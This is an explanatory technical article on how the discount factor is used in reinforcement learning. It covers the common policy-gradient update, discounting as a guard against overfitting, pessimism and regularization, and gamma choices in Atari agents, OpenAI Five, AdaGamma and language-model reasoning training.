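The common update nevertheless leads to B. At γ = 0, the critic estimates only immediate rewards. The first decision contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update, and the second contributes −4p(1 − p), since B's immediate reward is higher by 4. The sum is −2p(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and 1, so p falls towards 0. The policy approaches a discounted return of −1 and an undiscounted return of −99, the worst possible by either standard.

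Both exact gradients would have raised p. With γ = 0, the discounted gradient is 2p(1 − p), because the outer weight removes the second decision. The undiscounted gradient is 198p(1 − p), because its critic includes the later 100. The common update gives the second decision full weight but omits its main consequence.

The same thing can happen at a less extreme discount factor, such as γ = 0.99, if a thousand empty steps separate the first decision from the second and another thousand separate the second from the large reward. The example also depends on one parameter controlling both decisions. Something similar happens whenever an agent cannot tell two states apart or a neural network treats them alike.

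Nota and Thomas also reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. All eight left out the outer weight, and only one of the eight papers pointed this out. The A3C and ACKTR papers misstated which gradient their formula gives. An October 2026 revision clarifies that the proof covers only an update summed over whole runs of the current policy. The proof does not settle what soft actor-critic optimizes, for example, because that algorithm learns from stored data and adds a bonus for random behaviour.

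### The common update as an approximation

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, later gave a partial defence. For runs of limited length, he showed that the undiscounted return is a weighted sum of discounted values:

undiscounted return = sum over states of [ w(s) × V(s) ]

The weight w(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits to s. Changing the policy changes both V and w, but the common update includes only the effect on V. It raises the discounted values of the states that the agent currently visits, as if the policy did not affect which states those are.

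Only the visits in w depend on the policy, and they are multiplied by 1 − γ, so the omitted part is at most a constant times 1 − γ. In the example with the reward of 100, the common update is (200γ − 2)p(1 − p), which is 200(1 − γ)p(1 − p) less than the undiscounted gradient. It points in the right direction whenever γ exceeds 0.01. Nota proved that an algorithm can reach a point where the undiscounted gradient is zero if it raises γ towards 1 quickly enough as it reduces the size of its updates. However, the constant that multiplies 1 − γ can be very large in long runs, so a fixed γ of 0.99 does not guarantee a small error.

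The update can also work for the discounted objective. In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that it reaches the highest discounted return if the policy is a table with separate parameters for each state and a run can start in any state. With such a policy, reweighting the states affects how fast the agent learns in each one, but improving the policy in one state never requires making it worse in another. Leaving out the weight can make learning faster or slower, depending on the environment. For more general policies, Wang and colleagues showed that the gap between the common update and the exact gradient, both suitably rescaled, shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ.

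Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, likewise describe the common update as one part of the undiscounted gradient. They also show how to move gradually from a discount factor γ to a higher one, γ′, by adding terms to the ordinary value at γ. To get each new term, they treat the previous one as a new stream of rewards, discount it at γ and multiply the result by γ′ − γ.

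An agent that earns a reward of 1 per step forever has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ′ = 0.999. The expansion gives 100, then 100 + 90 = 190, then 190 + 81 = 271, approaching 1,000. Adding terms reduces the bias but can increase the noise, because each new term needs estimates from more distant states.

Tang and colleagues tested the method with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, on simulated robots that they scored by total reward over 1,000 steps. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 generally made performance worse, but mixing in the two-term estimate with a weight of 0.01 generally improved it. In a second experiment, they applied the expansion to the weights on the updates, which moves them from γᵗ towards being almost equal. Using 100 terms beyond the first usually beat standard PPO. They suspect that this helped because actions near the end of a run have less time to affect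 the score, although standard PPO gives them full weight.

### More than a reduction in noise

Reducing noise only partly explains why a discounted critic helps. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020), Zhang, Laroche and colleagues trained PPO on MuJoCo robots with five discount factors from 0.95 to 1 in the critic and scored it by undiscounted reward. The best factor was always below 1, even when they trained the critic on one-step targets, which are less noisy than full returns.

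They then gave the critic several sampled next states for each state and averaged over them, which should reduce noise. This did little or no harm at γ = 0.99 but made performance much worse in four of six tasks at γ = 1. The critic had not trained on the extra states, so its estimates probably generalized less well at γ = 1.

To separate noise from the length of the horizon, Zhang and colleagues replaced the discounted critic with one that predicts the plain sum of the next H rewards. Unlike γ, H does not scale the noise in the critic's targets. A horizon shorter than the full run of 1,000 steps usually worked best. But when the network learned all horizons from 1 to 1,024 together, the longest was almost always among the best. This suggests that long horizons need different internal features from short ones, and that a network trained only on horizons up to H learns useful features more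 easily if H is moderate. They conclude that γ in the critic balances bias, variance and the difficulty of learning a good internal representation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of omitting the outer weight, γᵗ, using the discounted return as the score on 12 combinations of robot and discount factor. Standard PPO, which omits the weight, beat the version that includes it in 8 of the 12, although that version was designed for this score. They suggest that the late steps help the network learn useful features, so the additional weight that standard PPO gives each step, 1 − γᵗ, acts as an extra training task.

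To check this, they gave the network two outputs. One controlled the robot and learned with the weight γᵗ. The other learned with the weight 1 − γᵗ and could affect the robot only through the layers the two outputs shared. This version improved on the exact one in all 8 cases and roughly matched standard PPO in 5, so better features seem to explain much of the benefit.

The last experiment reversed the sign of every reward after γᵗ fell below 0.05, which happens at step 59 when γ = 0.95. These later rewards hardly affected the discounted score, but maximising them required the opposite behaviour. Standard PPO did much worse than both the exact version and the one with two outputs in 10 of 12 cases. Its updates were still changing the policy to suit rewards that had almost no weight in the stated objective.

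It is therefore misleading to say that an agent trained with the common update maximizes the discounted return at γ = 0.99. The update gives roughly the next hundred steps as much weight at step 900 as at step 0, whereas the stated objective gives almost no weight to anything after step 900. Reporting the undiscounted score doesn't correct the description, because the critic still gives little weight to consequences that take much longer than a hundred steps to arrive. Determining what training rewarded requires checking where γ appears in the update rule.

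## Discounting as a guard against overfitting

An agent that plans ahead needs a model of its environment, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. If the agent estimates those probabilities from only a few observations, the plan that scores best in the model may rely on coincidences in the data. A lower discount factor can prevent some of these mistakes, even when the designer cares about the distant future.

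### Tetris with a low discount factor

In Tetris, a line cleared late in the game counts as much as an early one, so the natural evaluation discount is 1. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, nevertheless got their best results with a training discount γ between 0.84 and 0.88. Their program cleared a little over 20,000 lines per game in that range, compared with about 4,000 at γ = 1. It used value iteration, but estimated each board's value from a few standard features because Tetris has far too many boards to list in a table.

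The possible loss combines discount error, which comes from using the wrong γ, and approximation error, which comes from calculating values inexactly. Lowering γ increases the discount error but reduces the approximation error, because mistakes about later states then carry less weight. When the evaluation discount is 0.9 and each sweep has an error of 1% of the largest possible value, the upper bound on the combined loss is lowest at a training discount of about 0.77.

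Petrik and Scherrer did not think that this fully explained the Tetris result, because the standard bounds greatly exaggerate the approximation error when γ is close to 1. They added another explanation, based on how rarely the program receives a reward. A line has ten squares and a piece covers four, so clearing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, but approximation errors enter at every move. Lowering γ can therefore remove more error than useful information about rewards.

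### Planning with a model estimated from few samples

The errors in Tetris came from a crude formula for values. Jiang and colleagues studied an agent that calculates values exactly but uses a model estimated from limited data.

Suppose an agent chooses once between two doors. The left door pays 1 immediately and the right door pays nothing. Each door then leads with equal probability to a room that pays 1 per step forever or to an empty room. The left door is better by 1 at every discount factor. The agent knows the rewards but not the probabilities, so it tries each door twice and estimates the probabilities from the observed frequencies.

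With probability 5/16, the right door leads to the rewarding room more often in these trials. The agent multiplies the difference in frequency by the value of the rewarding room, γ/(1 − γ), and compares the result with the reward of 1 it would give up.

| γ | Value of the paying room | Probability of choosing the wrong door |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0% |

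At γ = 0.99, the agent would have to try each door about 20,000 times to reduce the risk to 2%. The mistake lowers the return by only 1 here, but a longer task can contain many such choices.

A low γ is harmful if the doors really differ. Suppose the right door leads to the rewarding room 90% of the time and the left door only 10%. At γ = 0.4, the agent still goes left, even if it knows these probabilities exactly. This lowers its expected return, measured at γ = 0.99, by about 78.

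Jiang and colleagues compare this with overfitting in ordinary machine learning, where an overly flexible model fits the noise in its training data. They fix the rewards and count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, which always takes the highest immediate reward (assuming no ties). Raising γ never removes a policy from the set. With 10 states and 2 actions, the set contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies once γ is high enough, unless the agent can get the maximum reward in every state.

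Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 cannot shrink the set of policies that can be optimal. If we take any environment and add a 10 in 11 chance at each step that the agent stays in the same state, an agent with γ = 0.99 ranks all policies in the new environment exactly as an agent with γ = 0.9 ranks them in the original. Any policy that is optimal at 0.9 in the original environment is therefore optimal at 0.99 in the new one.

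### The bound, term by term

Let γₑ be the evaluation discount and γ the training discount, and suppose the agent has n samples of what follows each action in each state. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss is at most

Rmax × [1/(1 − γₑ) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2Rmax/(1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAP/δ)/(2n)]

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and P is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ.

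The bias term, before the plus sign, is the largest reward, Rmax, times the difference between the two effective horizons. For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, it is (100 − 10) Rmax = 90 Rmax. It is zero if the two discount factors are equal.

The estimation term, after the plus sign, is an upper bound on the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. Quadrupling the data halves this term, but raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies its factor 1/(1 − γ)² by 100, and P may grow as well.

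The table gives the total for 10 states, 2 actions, Rmax = 1 and δ = 0.05. It uses the maximum possible value of P, 1,024, for both discount factors.

| Samples per state and action | Bound at γ = 0.9 | Bound at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 142 | 5,218 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 522 |
| 1,000,000 | 90.5 | 52 |

According to the bound, 0.9 is the safer choice up to about 330,000 samples per state and action. But no policy can lose more than 100 in this environment, so the three numbers above 100 guarantee nothing. The bias term is also very pessimistic. In the two-loop example, an agent that plans at 0.9 goes right and loses nothing when judged at 0.99. The bound explains why an intermediate γ can be best, but it is too loose for a designer to use to choose one.

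Lefebvre and Durand criticize this bound for ignoring the structure of the environment. For example, if actions do not affect which state comes next, planning at γ = 0 loses no value, however patient the designer is. Their own bound accounts for how much actions influence the next state and how much values differ between states.

### How the best discount factor changed with data

Jiang and colleagues tested their prediction on 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, using an evaluation discount of 0.99. The agent estimated its model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each, then planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual environment. Even with 50 runs, the average best discount was no higher than about 0.65.

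In a similar test, performance in the estimated model kept improving as γ rose, while performance in the real environment first improved and then got worse. The estimated model differed slightly from the real environment, and the agent was increasingly optimizing for the model.

A designer can choose γ by cross-validation. For each candidate γ, the designer plans with a model estimated from one part of the data, then scores the policy in a model estimated from the rest, using the evaluation discount. In these experiments, no fixed γ was best for every amount of data, but cross-validation came close to the best one each time. Its scores can be biased because a model estimated from a small validation set can make the environment look less random than it is.

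*POMRL* (2022) also found that the best training discount increased as the number of samples per task rose from 5 to 50. Planning further ahead can reduce performance with modern neural networks too. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how many steps an agent planned ahead in a learned model, without retraining the model. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 9% to 86% lower than at the standard depth of 6, which the paper attributes to prediction errors that accumulate with each step.

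### A penalty on large values

An agent can also overfit without a model. Ron Amit, Ron Meir and Kamil Ciosek show in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that a lower γ in temporal-difference learning is equivalent to a penalty on large value estimates. With one table entry per state and a step size α, each update is

change in V(s) = α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose the evaluation discount is 0.99 and the training discount is 0.9. Since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, we can multiply everything in the brackets by 1.1 and divide α by 1.1:

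change in V(s) = (α/1.1)[1.1r + 0.99V(s′) − 1.1V(s)]

Now split 1.1V(s) into V(s) and 0.1V(s):

change in V(s) = (α/1.1)[1.1r + 0.99V(s′) − V(s)] − (α/1.1) × 0.1V(s)

The part in brackets is an ordinary update with a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards 10% larger. The last part pulls the estimate towards zero. Since 0.1V(s) is the slope of 0.05V(s)², including it is the same as adding a penalty of 0.05V(s)² to a loss of half the squared error. For other discount factors, the penalty is V(s)² times (γₑ − γ)/(2γ), so it gets stronger as γ falls.

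For a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, the update at γ = 0.99 with the larger rewards would give a value of 110 without the penalty. The penalty lowers this to 10, the correct value at γ = 0.9.

With little data, a few lucky rewards can make a state look far better than it is, and a penalty on large values limits this error. But the penalty also reduces large values that are correct. Each visit to a state in the training data applies the penalty once, so rarely visited states get less of it and unvisited states get none.

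Amit and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random 4-by-4 grids with an evaluation discount of 0.99. A lower training discount made the value estimates much more accurate when the agent had few runs to learn from. The lower discount helped more when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid, since a short run then shows only a small part of the environment. L2 regularization, a standard penalty on the squares of a model's parameters, worked about equally well. Combining it with a lower training discount could considerably improve the policies learned on the grids.

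They also trained simulated MuJoCo robots for at most 200,000 steps and scored them by their undiscounted reward. The best training discount was around 0.99 at 200,000 steps and generally lower with fewer steps. L2 regularization did better on some robots and worse on others, so the close match between the two methods did not carry over to neural networks.

### The same prior for every action

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues give another interpretation of discounting for agents that plan with an estimated model, in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (2023) and the longer *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (2024). Planning with a discount factor of 0.9 produces the same best policy as planning with 0.99 in a model changed so that, at every step, the agent has a 1 in 11 chance of jumping to a randomly chosen state, whatever it does.

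The jump has the same probability and the same possible destinations for every state and action, so it adds the same constant to the value of every action. This constant doesn't change which action is best, and dropping it leaves the original model with a discount factor of 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9.

In statistical terms, the agent mixes the observed frequencies with a prior, an assumption about the probabilities that it holds before seeing any data. We can express the strength of a prior as a number of imaginary observations. Normally that number is fixed, so the prior matters less as real observations accumulate. With a training discount of 0.9, the prior always has a weight of 1/11, so the number of imaginary observations grows with the data:

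| Real observations of an action | Imaginary observations implied by γ = 0.9 | Weight of that prior | Weight of a fixed prior worth 10 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% | 91% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 1% |

Discounting handles uneven data poorly. An action that the agent has tried once needs a strong prior, while one it has tried a thousand times needs almost none, but discounting gives the prior the same weight in both cases. The prior also has the same destinations for every action, which is a bad assumption if actions lead to very different places. Rathnam and colleagues found that a uniform prior with a fixed number of imaginary observations did better than a lower γ in all their test environments.

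They also propose setting the weight separately for each state and action. Their formula minimizes the expected squared error of the estimated probabilities:

weight of the prior = K/(K + number of observations)

K is larger when an action's outcome is more random. If an action in a ten-state environment leads to one of two states with equal probability, K is 1.25. The prior then has a weight of 20% after 5 observations and about 1% after 100. If an action always leads to the same state, K is 0 and the agent should rely only on the data.

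Calculating K requires the true probabilities, so in practice the agent uses its estimates. These may be poor when data are scarce, but in experiments by Rathnam and colleagues the method still did better than using one weight for all actions. Their versions for agents without a model did not. The separate weights can't be turned into separate discount factors, because the jump would then add a different amount to each action's value. Some other methods instead choose state-dependent discounts directly.

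### Pessimism about untested actions

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions itself. It may overestimate an action that rarely appears in the data and have no way to test that estimate. Many offline algorithms are therefore deliberately pessimistic about such actions.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a lower γ is itself a form of pessimism. It gives the same policy as planning for the worst case when an opponent can, with some small probability at each step, move the agent to any state. The logic is the same as for the random jump, since the opponent always picks the worst state and the agent's actions cannot prevent it.

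Hu and colleagues tested the effect on simulated robots. Each dataset had 50 runs of moderate quality and up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. The table shows scores for TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that already keeps the agent close to the actions in its data. The scores are roughly on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Random fragments | Walker, γ = 0.99 | Walker, γ = 0.95 | Hopper, γ = 0.99 | Hopper, γ = 0.95 |
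|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 45.7 | 15.4 | 47.9 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 46.8 | 3.0 | 47.0 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 | 1.5 | 46.3 |

Without random fragments, the lower γ did worse, so its pessimism can hurt performance. With 50 or more random fragments, the lower γ prevented a collapse. On a third robot, a running cheetah, the choice of γ made little difference to this algorithm.

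A lower γ also helped on large datasets when the algorithm had few other safeguards. On a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen, a version of soft actor-critic scored 3.6 at γ = 0.99 and 97.1 at γ = 0.95. Hu and colleagues still consider lowering γ too coarse to match the best offline algorithms, because one value applies to all states and actions. When they strengthened TD3+BC's other safeguard, the best γ generally went up, which suggests that this safeguard and a lower γ have partly the same effect.

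Their theory also suggests that γ should increase with the amount of data. They set it to (1 − ε) times the evaluation discount, where ε is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the dataset's size. If the evaluation discount is 0.99 and a γ of 0.9 is right for some dataset, then γ should be about 0.945 with four times as much data and about 0.98 with a hundred times as much. In their experiments with TD3+BC, the best γ did increase as they added good runs to a dataset with 100 random fragments.

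### The more-data test

Suppose two designers both train at γ = 0.8. The first evaluates policies at 0.99 but trains at 0.8 because the agent has little data. The second values a reward a fifth less for each step of delay. If both get much more data, the first should raise γ, because the risk of overfitting has fallen. The second should keep 0.8, since a higher γ could produce a policy that delays rewards too long. A discount factor that should rise as data accumulate therefore reflects the designer's limited data rather than a time preference.

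This test can be run as an experiment, unlike the earlier one, which imagines handing the designer an exact optimal policy. The designer trains on datasets of different sizes and finds which γ scores best for each size. The designer has to compute the score with the evaluation discount, so an outsider who doesn't know that discount would have to watch whether the designer raises γ as the data grow.

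The additional data must be informative about the choices the agent faces. Hu and colleagues added random fragments to their datasets, which made a lower γ more useful.

The best γ may also stop rising before it reaches the evaluation discount. In the two-loop example, every γ above 0.841 leads an exact planner to the right loop, so a patient designer with unlimited data has no reason to prefer 0.99 to 0.9.

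Even if the best γ does not rise as data is added, the designer may still be patient, because more data cannot correct every kind of error. Lefebvre and Durand trained agents to balance a pole on a cart and found that, with moderately noisy sensors, a shorter horizon could beat the usual γ of 0.98. More training data would not make the sensors more accurate. Similarly, the crude formula for values in Tetris would remain crude after any number of games. To find out whether a low γ in Tetris reflects a preference, one would have to give the program a better way to represent the board and see whether the best γ moved towards 1.

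## How the discount factor is chosen, from game agents to language models

Designers usually judge game-playing agents and language models by an undiscounted score, such as points, wins or correct answers. Many designers still train these systems with a γ below 1. In most cases they do so to help the system learn, but some designers of language models do it because they want shorter answers.

### Atari: training at 0.99, scoring at 1

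In 2015, researchers at DeepMind published DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen image. They trained it at γ = 0.99. DQN chose an action every fourth frame at 60 frames per second, so its effective horizon of 100 steps lasted less than seven seconds. But they reported undiscounted scores over games of up to five minutes, as van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) point out in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*.

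Even when a task is scored by the undiscounted sum of rewards, a lower γ can produce a higher score. Van Seijen and colleagues built small tasks scored by the total reward over 12 steps. In one, an exact optimizer with a high γ went for a large reward first and ran out of time before reaching a smaller one. With a low γ, it took the nearer, smaller reward first and had time to collect both. A high γ was better in another task, where the agent had to accept a small penalty to get a large reward later.

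Neural networks usually do badly at low discount factors, and impatience is only one possible reason. Van Seijen and colleagues separated impatience from other causes using a task with a row of 50 states, where the agent steps left or right and gets a reward only at the ends. Going left is best in every state at every γ, so impatience should not change the agent's behaviour. A learner with one table entry per state did well at all discount factors. When neighbouring states shared parameters, performance collapsed below a threshold γ, which rose as more states shared each parameter.

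Many researchers blamed the poor performance of low discount factors on small action gaps. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best, and a low γ makes it tiny in states far from the reward. However, multiplying all rewards by 100 made the gaps 100 times larger and barely changed the results. Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that performance suffers because the gaps differ too much between states.

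Suppose that every move succeeds and reaching the left end gives a reward of 1. An agent n steps from that end gets a discounted return of γ^(n−1) by going straight left. If it first steps right and then goes left, it takes two more steps, so its return is γ^(n+1). The two returns therefore differ by γ^(n−1)(1 − γ²).

| Steps from the reward | Gap at γ = 0.5 | Gap at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.020 |
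| 11 | 0.0007 | 0.018 |
| 21 | 0.0000007 | 0.016 |

At γ = 0.5, a reward 20 steps away is discounted to about a millionth of its size, so an error that is harmless near the reward can be far larger than the values that far away. Taking logarithms of the values fixes this. If one action leads to the reward two steps sooner than another, the gap between their logarithms is −2 ln γ, or about 1.39, at every distance. The method adds a small constant before taking the logarithm, since 0 has no logarithm. It also averages random outcomes on the ordinary scale, because averaging logarithms gives too low a value. If a reward is equally likely to be 1 or 0.01, its mean is 0.505, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.1.

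With this change, agents did much better at low discount factors. So when an agent with a low γ misses a distant reward, it may have failed to learn the values its objective implies.

### OpenAI Five: raising γ during training

OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, beat the world champions at the strategy game Dota 2 in April 2019. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) say the goal was to maximize the probability of beating professional players. Under that goal, a late win is worth as much as an early one.

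The designers of OpenAI Five raised the discount factor as the agent improved. OpenAI (2018) reported an increase from 0.998 to 0.9997 within one training run. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a higher value of 1 − 1/6,300, or about 0.99984. The game runs at 30 frames per second and the agent acted on every fourth frame, so a step lasts 0.133 seconds and a typical 45-minute game has about 20,000 steps.

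| γ | Half-life in steps | Half-life in game time | Weight of a win 20,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 346 | 46 seconds | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.9997 | 2,310 | 5.1 minutes | 0.002 |
| 0.99984 | 4,366 | 9.7 minutes | 0.04 |

At γ = 0.998, the final win had almost no weight at the start of a game. The agent could still learn because it also received rewards for actions such as collecting gold and killing opponents. These rewards arrive much sooner than the win, so a low γ gives them more weight compared with winning. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* describes the high γ as a way to prioritise destroying towers and winning the game above gold and kills.

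Berner and colleagues used γ as an algorithmic device rather than a time preference. They took a skilled agent that they had trained with an effective horizon of three minutes and continued its training with longer horizons by raising γ. Its win rate rose up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the last increases helped less. They started from a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to plan that far ahead. A designer who preferred early rewards would have had no reason to raise γ when the agent got better.

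The finished agent used up items and slow-recharging abilities more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better moment. This could be impatience, but it could equally be good judgment about when to use them. Berner and colleagues didn't test whether the discount factor affected this behavior.

### Letting the algorithm choose

Some later systems adjust γ automatically. DeepMind's Agent57, which in 2020 became the first agent to beat a human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set, learned a family of policies with different discount factors. A separate rule chose among them, favouring those that had recently scored the most undiscounted points. The designers did not settle on a single γ, so none of these discount factors can be read as their time preference.

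In 2018, Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver had an algorithm learn γ by gradient steps. The agent updates its policy with the current γ, measures how well the new policy does on fresh experience, and then changes γ in the direction that would have improved the update. This measurement also needs a discount factor, which they chose by hand and kept fixed. The learned γ is clearly an algorithmic device. The algorithm uses the fixed one to evaluate policies, even though the final Atari score is not discounted.

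In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) learn a separate discount factor, γ, for each state. They argue that if the designer wants a high undiscounted return, the γ that best balances bias and noise may differ between states.

In Wang and colleagues' method, a small network takes the state as input and outputs a γ between 0.9 and 0.999. If the network is trained to minimize the temporal-difference error, r + γ(s)V(s′) − V(s), it can reduce the error by shrinking γ, because γ is part of the target and a smaller γ makes the target depend less on uncertain later values. When they trained it this way, its output settled at about 0.911 in almost every state.

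AdaGamma instead uses the next few steps, usually five. It adds the rewards from those steps to the estimated value of the final state, using a separate reference discount of about 0.98, and adjusts γ(s) until r + γ(s)V(s′) matches the total. If the immediate reward is 0 and the next state has an estimated value of 10, a five-step total of 9.9 gives a γ of 0.99, and a total of 9.5 gives 0.95. A low γ here means that the next state's estimated value was too high compared with the five-step total.

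The table shows average rewards for two base algorithms. "Best constant" is the highest score among the fixed discount factors that Wang and colleagues tried.

| Algorithm and task | γ = 0.99 | Best constant | AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, safe navigation | 27.8 | 28.0 | 28.3 |
| SAC, Humanoid | 5,371 | 6,346 | 6,908 |
| SAC, Ant | 3,101 | 3,779 | 4,130 |
| PPO, safe navigation | 22.6 | 25.7 | 26.3 |
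| PPO, Humanoid | 412 | 456 | 477 |
| PPO, Ant | 990 | 1,065 | 1,172 |

AdaGamma came first in every comparison, but a better constant discount factor would have achieved much of the improvement. For SAC on Humanoid and Ant, the better constant accounts for almost two thirds of the gain. The remaining gain is convincing on Humanoid, where results hardly varied between runs. On Ant, AdaGamma's scores had a standard deviation of 1,155 over five runs, so its remaining lead of 351 could be chance. On the navigation task, the greater benefit was in safety, with SAC's average cost falling from 53 to 29.

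Wang and colleagues also ran a four-week trial in which the agent chose which coupons to offer about a million users of JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company. AdaGamma consistently produced more orders per user than standard SAC, with nearly the same spending on coupons. The trial had no group with a better-tuned constant γ, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from varying γ.

The learned discount factors depend on the algorithm as well as the task. On Ant, they averaged 0.973 with SAC and 0.999 with PPO, which correspond to effective horizons of 37 and 1,000 steps. On the other tasks the two averages were close. If γ described what the designers wanted from the Ant robot, it would not need to change with the learning algorithm. Pitis's discount also varies between states, and the Bellman equation has the same form, but there the discount is part of the preferences.

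### One reward at the end of an answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far and each token is an action. For mathematics and programming, a checking program often gives a single reward at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Training of this kind commonly uses γ = 1. Answers have a maximum length, so the return is finite without discounting. The expected undiscounted return is the probability of a correct answer, which is the accuracy the designer reports.

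Discounting would also do little to reduce noise here. The only reward comes at the end, so a lower γ shrinks an early token's signal and noise by the same factor.

However, γ = 1 can fail even when runs are finite. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* found that a form of Q-learning succeeded without discounting on a task whose runs differed greatly in length, while PPO had serious problems with variance.

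Even a γ close to 1 changes the objective a great deal when answers are long. At γ = 0.999 per token, a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight of about 0.37, and one 10,000 tokens away has a weight of about 0.00005. Suppose a model can solve a problem by a quick method that takes 1,000 tokens and works 40% of the time, or by a careful one that takes 2,000 tokens and works 90% of the time. At γ = 0.999, the quick method has a discounted value of 0.4 × 0.37 = 0.15 and the careful one 0.9 × 0.135 = 0.12, so training would favour the quick method even though it usually fails. The careful method has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.9992.

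### Discounting to get shorter answers

Long answers cost money and take time, so a designer may want a model to be brief as well as correct. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use the discount factor for this purpose.

Let p be the probability of a correct answer and L the average length of the correct ones, and write ε for 1 − γ. A correct answer that ends at token n has the discounted value (1 − ε)^(n−1), which is approximately 1 − (n − 1)ε if ε is small. Wrong answers are worth 0. Averaging over all answers gives

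J ≈ p × [1 − ε(L − 1)]

As ε shrinks, differences in length affect the objective less, while differences in accuracy keep their full effect. When γ is close to 1, the objective therefore ranks policies by accuracy and breaks ties by length. The table shows the exact values for three policies, each with a fixed answer length.

| Policy | Accuracy | Tokens | Value at γ = 0.99999 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
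|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 500 | 0.8955 | 0.546 |
| B | 90% | 400 | 0.8964 | 0.604 |
| C | 88% | 100 | 0.8791 | 0.797 |

At γ = 0.99999, B wins because it is as accurate as A and shorter. At γ = 0.999, C wins although it makes more mistakes. C overtakes B when γ falls below about 0.99993.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is a threshold discount factor above which the best policy has the highest accuracy in the set and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers. Their proof adapts the argument behind the Blackwell threshold. They also derive an upper limit for their threshold, but it depends on the number of states, which for a language model is the number of possible texts. This makes the limit far too close to 1 to be useful.

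The approximation also requires a small ε. Its error is at most (H − 1)(H − 2)ε²/2, where H is the maximum length. With H = 2,000, this bound is 0.0002 at γ = 0.99999 but 2 at γ = 0.999, which is too large to be informative.

Discounting reduces the reward for longer answers only when they are correct. A wrong answer scores 0 whether it has 50 tokens or 5,000, so the model gains nothing by giving up early on a hard problem. If every answer instead lost a fixed amount per token, a short wrong answer would score better than a long one. Ayoub and colleagues treat small per-token penalties as producing the same ordering as discounting, with accuracy first and length second. Both methods do put accuracy first, but they can break ties in accuracy differently.

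### What Ayoub and colleagues discounted

The reward in their experiments was

R = γ^K × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + formatting reward

where K counts only the tokens in the reasoning part of the answer. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out the tags that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from the end of long numbers. They left the formatting reward undiscounted because its only purpose is to get well-structured answers.

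They trained with GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Without discounting, a question that the model always answers correctly gives no signal about correctness, because all the rewards are equal. With discounting, the shorter correct answers score above average. The factor γ^K applies to the reward of the complete answer, so it changes the objective, unlike the common shortcut of discounting only in the critic.

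If the model changes too fast during this training, it may learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Ayoub and colleagues therefore penalized the model for moving far from a recent copy of itself. They also evened out the amount of text that the discounted and undiscounted models trained on, since shorter answers would otherwise have meant less training data.

They chose γ by looking for the lowest value that did not reduce accuracy during training. The table compares models trained with and without discounting. AMC, AIME and Olympiad are sets of competition problems, and Minerva contains technical questions.

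| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 217.6 | 170.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125.4 | 108.7 |
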